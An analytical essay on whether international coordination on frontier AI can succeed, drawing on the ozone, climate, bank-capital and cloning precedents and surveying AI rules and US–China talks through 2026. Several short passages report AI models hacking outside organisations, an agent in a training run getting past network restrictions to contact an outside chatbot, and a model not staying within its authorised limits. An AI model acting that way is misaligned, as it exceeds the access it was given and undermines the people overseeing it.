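Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals for refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont then had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but warned that they supported 200,000 American jobs.

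Consumers reacted before the government did. The household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) reported that emissions from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The aerosol industry had therefore cut these emissions by about 40% before federal agencies ordered an end to most CFC sprays in March 1978. It could do so because other gases and simple pumps worked nearly as well.

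The ban did little to limit CFCs worldwide. The governments of the main European producers refused to copy it, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of it. World production dipped, then began rising again in the early 1980s, and by 1985 only about 30% of it was American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to restrict other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the plan. The proposal stalled as new studies predicted less damage and the Reagan administration took office. DuPont also stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

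In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont announced its support for worldwide limits on CFC production. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it did so largely for commercial reasons. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. Customers could bear the increase because coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If coolant made up 1% of the price, for example, a substitute that cost six times as much would make the refrigerator 5% more expensive.

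DuPont also expected strict rules at home if it did nothing. A treaty was likely to be milder and would also bind its European competitors. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont, the largest producer, could therefore accept an international agreement more easily than a national law.

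DuPont said it was following the science. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, three weeks after its chairman said it had no intention of doing so. In between, a scientific panel reported ozone losses of up to 3% over populated parts of the United States and Europe (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had in effect already made the decision in 1986. But profit alone does not explain the timing either, since the company had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s and shelved them. The substitutes became profitable because of regulation, which the ozone hole had made likely.

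Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists the United States and 22 other countries as the first signatories and says they agreed to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. Each new member therefore left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, which gave them more reason to join.

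The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. After these countries pointed out that industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, richer countries also set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change. By April 1993 the protocol had 107 members, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

After 1987, national and international rules tightened in turn. The EPA put the 50% cut into American law in 1988, using tradable allowances. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and Congress passed a similar law with stricter interim limits. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline to the end of 1995, and the other members adopted almost the same date later that year.

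The United States had an advantage in regulating CFCs that it may not have with AI. In the 1980s, the EPA estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if no other country made cuts, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. The benefit would be larger if other countries made cuts too.

### Climate

Greenhouse gases posed a similar problem but were much more expensive to cut. In 1995, governments agreed that the next climate treaty would set binding limits only for developed countries (Congressional Research Service, *Global Climate Change Treaty*). In July 1997, five months before negotiators were due to finish that treaty in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Democrat Robert Byrd and Republican Chuck Hagel (*Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the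 treaty).

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), which had 65 sponsors from both parties, set two conditions for signing any new climate agreement. Developing countries, including China and India, had to accept scheduled emissions limits in the same period as developed ones, and the agreement could not seriously harm the American economy. The senators noted that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of the United States and other developed countries as early as 2015.

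The resolution was not binding, but President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol for approval, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption for countries such as China and India. Concern about foreign competition appears to have blocked action at home almost completely. But the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988, according to the U.S. government, although that treaty also gave developing countries easier terms. I think cost explains much of the difference, because a limit on fossil fuels affects nearly every business, while few voters would notice a new refrigerant.

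Some senators may have been willing to limit emissions if China did too, while others may have opposed any limit and found China a convenient reason to give. We can't tell from a unanimous vote how many belonged to each group. The condition about economic harm would have let a senator reject even a treaty that bound every country.

The climate bill of 2009 is a partial test, because its sponsors tried to deal with foreign competition directly. The bill would have capped American emissions and required companies to hold permits for them. Industries that compete with imports, such as steel and cement, would have received free permits, and importers could later have had to buy permits for goods from countries without similar limits. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, but Senate leaders dropped it in July 2010 without a floor vote. Senators from states that depended on coal or heavy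 industry still feared higher energy prices, and the country was recovering from a deep recession. These protections were not enough to pass the bill, so foreign competition was probably only part of the problem.

Opponents continued to use the Byrd–Hagel conditions. Lieberman argued in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* that the resolution applied to all later climate talks as well as Kyoto.

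The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute by requiring less of each country. Countries choose their own targets and report on their progress, but face no penalty for missing the targets. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had announced national goals together in 2014, which weakened the argument that China would do nothing. Because the targets were not legally binding, Obama could join without the Senate's approval. His successors could leave just as easily. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026.

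Other governments accepted costs that Congress would not. The European Union has limited emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. Britain wrote long-term emissions targets into law in 2008. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and supporters cited competition with China as a reason to vote for them. Rivalry makes it easier to pass subsidies for domestic companies but harder to pass rules that cost them money. An American government could probably use the same argument to fund AI safety research, but a limit on training would face the same opposition as the climate bill.

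### Bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners would lose before depositors do. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers consider it expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors. Suppose shareholders want 15% a year and depositors 5%. A bank that has to fund another $4 million of a $100 million loan with capital instead of deposits then pays an extra $400,000 a year, or 0.4% of the loan. A foreign bank with looser rules can therefore offer the borrower a lower interest rate.

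After Mexico and other countries stopped repaying their debts in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital but feared that they would lose business to foreign banks. Its 1983 law on international lending, reproduced by Justia, therefore gave regulators more power over banks with too little capital. It also instructed the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to press other major banking countries to strengthen their own banks' capital.

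American regulators set a common minimum for bank capital in 1985, but it did not reflect how risky a bank's loans were. In January 1987 they and the Bank of England published a joint proposal that did, and said they hoped other countries would follow (Bank of England, *Agreed proposal of the US Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities and the BoE*, 1987). The American regulators then postponed the new rule, partly to get more countries to agree, according to the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. A committee of regulators from twelve countries, meeting in Basel, published a wider proposal that December, and their central bank governors approved it in July 1988. The resulting Basel Accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

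The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* gives two reasons for the Basel agreement: to make the banking system more stable and to remove an unfair advantage for banks in countries with looser rules. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that not everyone gained. In their account, American politicians proposed international rules to solve a political problem at home and wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other countries agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to prevent them from keeping the existing arrangement. New York and London were the two main international financial centres, and a foreign bank could hardly accept losing access to both.

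The official account fits much of this criticism, because removing an advantage hurts whoever has it. Japanese banks were among the largest in the world and had relatively little capital. But the accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which made the rule much easier to meet while Japanese share prices were high. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had adopted the standard by the late 1990s, with no mechanism to force them. Either way, American regulators found a strict rule easier to adopt once foreign banks faced it too.

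### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In the 1970s biologists restrained their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. They feared that altered bacteria might resist antibiotics or spread cancer-causing viruses. The pause appears to have held until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger, including the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

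The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject over the next two years but passed none. Scientists lobbied against legislation, and the experiments caused no known accidents. Britain set up its own advisory group, and many other countries drew on the British or American rules without a treaty.

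NIH could enforce its guidelines because universities depended on its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH took away part of his funding. Private companies did not depend on these grants and followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Conditions for a pause were unusually good. The pause lasted less than eight months and covered only a few experiments, and Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, did not yet exist. The scientists also knew one another and could see from published papers what others had done, but they could not see secret work. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was expanding its hidden biological weapons programme, in which it planned to use genetic engineering.

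A country can fail to ban something even when nearly everyone opposes it, as the United States did with human cloning. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, President Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning people. The House of Representatives passed a ban in 2001 and another in 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Most members of Congress opposed cloning to produce a baby, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, and those who wanted to ban both would not accept a ban on only the first.

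The same disagreement divided the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, while the United States and others insisted that it also cover cloning for research. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The domestic and international attempts both failed because of disagreement over research cloning, and enforcement and fear of foreign competitors played little part.

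Britain avoided the deadlock by treating the two questions separately. It allowed research cloning under licence, and in December 2001 it banned reproductive cloning, within weeks of a court ruling that exposed a gap in the law. Supporters of a pause on AI could lose a majority to a similar deadlock if they insisted that a bill also settle copyright, jobs and military use.

Nobody has credibly demonstrated the birth of a cloned human. The lack of a federal ban or a treaty may have mattered little, because cloning a person would be dangerous, most scientists disapproved, and few people wanted it enough to pay. Frontier AI differs in that many customers are willing to pay for it.

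### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so, as with arms treaties, they can't tell us how often regulation succeeds. But they do suggest what made agreement easier:

| | Substitute | Few producers | Domestic industry wanted rivals bound | Market power over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, at a higher price | Yes | Yes | Strong |
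| Climate | Too costly for many uses at the time | No | Many companies wanted no limits at all | Some, little used |
| Bank capital | Banks could keep lending | No, but few financial centres | Yes | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA | Weakened bacteria | Few laboratories | Little competition | Not needed |
| Human cloning | Little demand | Few laboratories | Little competition | Not used |
| Frontier AI | Existing models, for some uses | Yes | Divided | Strong in chips, weak in software |

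AI clearly meets the condition about producers, for both models and chips. A pause between the two leading powers would also involve few parties and, as Gan notes, a large shared stake. But those two features are not enough to secure an agreement, since the 1946 talks on atomic energy had both and still failed.

The availability of substitutes is a harder condition to meet. During a pause, most customers would keep the products they rely on and lose only future improvements. But DuPont expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs, while an AI company would have nothing new to sell to satisfy investors who had paid for growth. A government that wants the most capable AI for its armed forces would not accept an older model as a substitute.

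A requirement to prove that models are safe comes closer to the ozone case, because companies that are good at safety could win customers from those that are not. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between campaigners and companies that stand to profit "coalitions of the green and the greedy". These alliances also make people suspicious, as the administration's complaint about moat-digging shows. Congress addressed this problem with CFCs by taxing them, so that producers would not keep all the profit from scarcity. It could likewise tax AI companies that gained from a licensing rule.

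Some American AI companies already want foreign developers to face limits, but so far have little reason to make this a priority. DuPont supported a treaty when it thought strict rules at home were coming anyway. Companies that expect no such rules can cite foreign competition to argue against them, as many did over Kyoto. The prospect of domestic regulation may therefore determine whether an industry supports or opposes an international agreement.

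China's position also resembles Japan's in Oatley and Nabors's account, since a common limit could preserve an American advantage. But Japan depended on the United States for its defence, and its banks needed access to New York. The United States has much less leverage over Chinese AI companies, and it has already restricted their access to its best chips, so it cannot use the threat of withholding them. It could offer to ease the restrictions, much as richer countries paid developing ones to give up CFCs. But the chips would also help China if it later broke the agreement.

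A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would work better for chips than for models. Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs or chips, but not the download of an open-weight model. A secret training run also leaves no trace comparable to the CFCs that violations of the Protocol release into the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public.

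How closely AI resembles each case therefore depends on the rule. A shared standard for testing models before release would resemble the Basel Accord, because companies could keep selling their products at a somewhat higher cost, and countries with large markets could require foreign developers to meet it too. A pause of several years would be closer to Kyoto, because the domestic costs would be high and many legislators would support it only if a rival country also took part.

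## How much coordination on AI has there been so far?

By early December 2026, several governments had adopted binding domestic rules for frontier AI, but no two rival states had jointly adopted any. No national law or treaty had limited how fast companies could develop more capable models.

To compare coordination within countries and between them, we can rank measures by how much they demand of developers. From least to most demanding, these are discussion, voluntary pledges, binding requirements to report or be audited, the power to keep a model off the market, and limits on development.

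| Step | Within a country or the European Union | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Bills and hearings in Congress | AI summits since 2023; US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) |
| Voluntary pledge | American model reviews (June 2026); White House accord (September 2026) | Human control of nuclear weapons (2024); human control of major military actions (November 2026, unwritten) |
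| Binding duty to report or be audited | US government (2024 to January 2025); EU (since August 2025); California (since January 2026); New York (from January 2027); Illinois (audits from January 2028) | None |
| Power to block a model | China (since August 2023); EU (since August 2026); American export controls (used for 18 days in June 2026) | None |
| Limit on development | None in law; companies have paused for short periods by choice | None |

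The highest-ranked domestic measure is two steps above the highest-ranked international one. But the ranking does not reflect how well a measure works, and the American use of export controls was hardly coordination, since it affected only one company.

### What American states have adopted

California came close to the fourth step in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and allowed the attorney general to sue them.

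Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Musk had supported it, and Anthropic had concluded, with some hesitation, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

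A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but it does not let California block a model.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban. From January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

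Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and will require independent audits of frontier models a year later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers that met the bodies' safety standards. Certified developers would get some protection against lawsuits.

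The governors of California and New York each accepted a law only once it could no longer keep a dangerous model off the market. Like the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues described, these laws are weak evidence about the chances of stricter rules.

The penalties are small too. SB 53 allows fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation, about a millionth of the 965 billion dollars at which investors valued Anthropic in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A public finding that a company had misled the state about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

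### Washington against the states

Since the Senate refused to freeze state AI laws in July 2025, the Trump administration has tried to override them without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

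Federal pressure may already have had some effect, though none of these steps is a statute. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered AI used in important decisions about people. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a version that relies on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's legislators had been arguing about the law since it passed.

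States keep passing AI laws anyway. Broadband Breakfast cites a trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count covers AI legislation of every kind, not just rules for frontier developers. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the trade group had asked him to veto it.

The FRONTIER Act may become stricter before Congress votes on it. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. These would bring federal oversight much closer to AI development. But Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus to help write bills and respond to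 incidents.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and the results of safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### A voluntary review and a blocked model

The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026, after new models proved able to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their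 cyber abilities.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the change to concern in the White House and the industry that the earlier version could lead to regulation. The final order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the company's most powerful model for general use. Mythos 5, available to a limited group of users, was the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic disabled both for every customer that day to be sure of complying.

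Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the reported technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find as much. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process for using that power.

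The suspension lasted 18 days. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended it with a letter on 30 June. Bove reports that the government had already let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities early access to new frontier models to test for weaknesses.

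Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The episode shows that a president can get a model off the market within hours, without a new law. Whether he could order a company to stop training remains unclear, because export controls govern who receives a technology, and the directive covered access to the finished models. The government also lifted the directive before any court could settle how far the power extends.

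The suspension is even weaker evidence that the government can coordinate the industry. It applied to one company while competitors kept selling models that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws. If a government restricts one company at a time, customers can switch to another.

The voluntary review looks more like coordination, because several companies can take part on the same terms. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6, and describes the arrangement as secret, "de facto" licensing. After what happened to Anthropic, a company could reasonably worry that refusing a review might have consequences, so the review is stronger in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests.

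However, outsiders cannot tell how strict the framework is because the government has not published it. A group of policy advocates asked Trump in September to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), and others have sued to obtain it. According to the Center for American Progress, the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. In this respect, Chinese models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do.

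### The White House accord

American companies made their most visible joint commitment on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord also covers systems far short of what researchers call superintelligence.

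The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should then assess the safeguards, and an independent board committee should receive the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

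The accord is not legally enforceable, and each company can choose its own auditor. A company could therefore follow every point and still train larger models as fast as it liked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, the accord includes most of the leading American developers, and its text leaves open whether its measures could become law. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

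### What the companies did together, and what they did alone

AI companies and their employees have asked more of governments than they have promised each other. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies warned that capabilities could soon exceed anyone's ability to control them. They urged the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

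In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a much more specific letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading company stopped, and Musk, who had signed, launched xAI four months later. Two leading companies supported the 2026 letter, but it does not define a method of pacing. Their support therefore shows that they agree on an aim, not that they would accept any particular limit.

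OpenAI and Anthropic both showed real restraint by pausing some of their work in 2026, but each acted alone. After the two companies disclosed in July that their models had hacked other organisations, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

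OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training its latest models only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

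Each company decided for itself what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to continue. Neither made its pause depend on the other's, and other developers did not have to join. Each also had its own reasons to stop after the incidents, since a model that hacks outsiders exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations. Such pauses show that a company will interrupt training to fix a specific fault, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop because AI in general was advancing too fast.

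The pauses were also short. OpenAI's pause in the summer lasted two weeks, which is about 4% of the time the AI Futures Project estimates the United States could pause before China caught up (about 12 months).

Companies have found it easier to cooperate on security. After the June suspension, Anthropic announced that it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. They also planned a shared guide for responding to jailbreaks. Every participant gains from this work and none has to slow down, so it avoids most of the problems that make a joint pause difficult.

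### Binding rules in Europe and China

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet duties such as documenting the training process. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

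The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with 50 billion dollars in revenue, 3% is 1.5 billion dollars, or 1,500 times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53.

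These powers are new, and models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also controls only sales in Europe, so a company that lost access to that market could keep training models in the United States and selling them elsewhere, though few would want to give up so many customers.

Meanwhile, the EU has delayed other parts of the act. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), most now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The EU's rules on powerful models took effect before these rules on use, although Koonin expects rules on use to be more feasible than rules on development. This is only a partial exception to his claim, because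 the rules on models set conditions for selling them and do not limit how capable they can become.

The EU's AI Act is an agreement among 27 states. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect European developers, but accepted a compromise. States can therefore adopt strict AI rules together. But these states are not military rivals, and they had already given the EU the power to pass laws by majority vote and a court to enforce them. The United States and China share no such institutions, and neither wants them, so the AI Act is better evidence about coordination among close allies than between rivals.

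China gained the power to block models before Europe did. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and, since July 2026, have restricted services that imitate human companions. Chinese regulators examine political content closely in the assessments, and they can keep a service off the market far more easily than American regulators can.

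However, the 2023 rules do not apply to research or to models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese company can train a model and use it internally without the assessment. The European power has a similar gap because it covers only models on the market. California's law partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. A power to block releases would therefore not have stopped OpenAI's internal models from escaping their test environment in July.

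### Agreements between states

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the rivals the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety plans. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set.

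On paper, the Seoul promise is the closest that companies in both countries have come to accepting a limit on development. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed that threshold, and Anthropic has since dropped a similar pledge from its own policy.

The later summits gave less attention to safety. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit a year later focused more on AI's economic and social benefits.

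Other international agreements place few requirements on frontier developers. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, legally binds the countries that ratify it. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cover national security or restrict training. The United States signed it, but China did not. China has since launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi called for AI that is "always under human control" at the organization's opening, according to the Center for American Progress.

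The United States and China first agreed on a specific use of AI in November 2024, when Biden and Xi said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful as a public commitment by China, but it changed little for the United States, whose official policy already kept a human involved in those decisions. It also gave neither government a way to check the other's compliance.

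Talks resumed under Trump. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 led the US and China to set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and to agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

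That gap could make the channel useless when it matters most. If an American model hacked a Chinese company, for instance, the US government might see a commercial matter while the Chinese government saw an attack. A vague duty to report lets each government stay silent about embarrassing accidents and still claim to have kept its word.

Before the visit, the Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks. It wanted the two sides to set up an incident channel, define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, start regular talks on pacing, and declare that research on controlling AI is best shared publicly. It also wanted their presidents to issue a joint statement about losing control of AI. The governments delivered the incident channel and a date for further talks. The White House ruled out anything much more ambitious. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios,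 wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China had been slightly more open to common rules, at least in its state media. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV suggested in a post separating genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. CCTV also said the United States should first show, through disclosure and outside audits, that its rules bind its own companies. The American accord of 29 September promised outside audits, but it was voluntary, so it would hardly satisfy the Chinese government, which had asked for proof that the rules were binding.

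### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a more general version. It quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026).

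Bessent's own description is vague. He said humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second rule is much narrower. It might allow a drone to choose a target by itself if the strike did not count as major.

The understanding has not required either country to give up an existing programme. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the Pentagon had announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September, and that two Senate bills to preserve human judgement in the use of military AI had not passed. No treaty or American statute backs the understanding. It still has some value because officials on both sides can now cite it when they argue for keeping people in control.

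When CNBC asked Bessent how the two countries could cooperate on AI while racing to develop it, he called these very different matters and said the United States must stay ahead. Trump told reporters that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he rejected any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", which would almost certainly include a limit on training.

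The American and Chinese governments had also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. This would be more useful than another general statement, because if evaluators in the two countries learned to trust each other's tests, a future agreement could build on them. But exchanging methods does not oblige either government to test a particular model or act on the result.

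As of 2 December, Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. American preparations did not suggest that the summit would produce an agreement on AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reports that the United States had narrowed the summit's agenda, and Stan adds that it had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

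### How far has anyone limited development?

No law in the United States, the EU or China sets a maximum size for a training run or a maximum rate of progress. Even SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on companies before training began, would not have capped what they could build. Domestic coordination has clearly achieved more than international coordination on reporting, audits and control over releases, but neither has succeeded in limiting development.

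Some domestic rules may slow AI development indirectly. A company that must test a model thoroughly or risk losing its European customers has a reason to spend more on safety, and perhaps to wait before training the next model. But it could also do the extra testing without slowing its research. Nobody has shown that the rules adopted so far have delayed a frontier model's development.

The clearest government limit on AI development is the US export controls on chips sold to China. But these controls are part of the competition between the two countries, and China has not agreed to them. The US has also applied them unevenly. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China.

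Congress finds chip export controls easier to support than limits on American AI companies. In November, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. No comparable proposal to limit training by American companies had both leaders' support.

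## Do domestic rules have to come before an international agreement?

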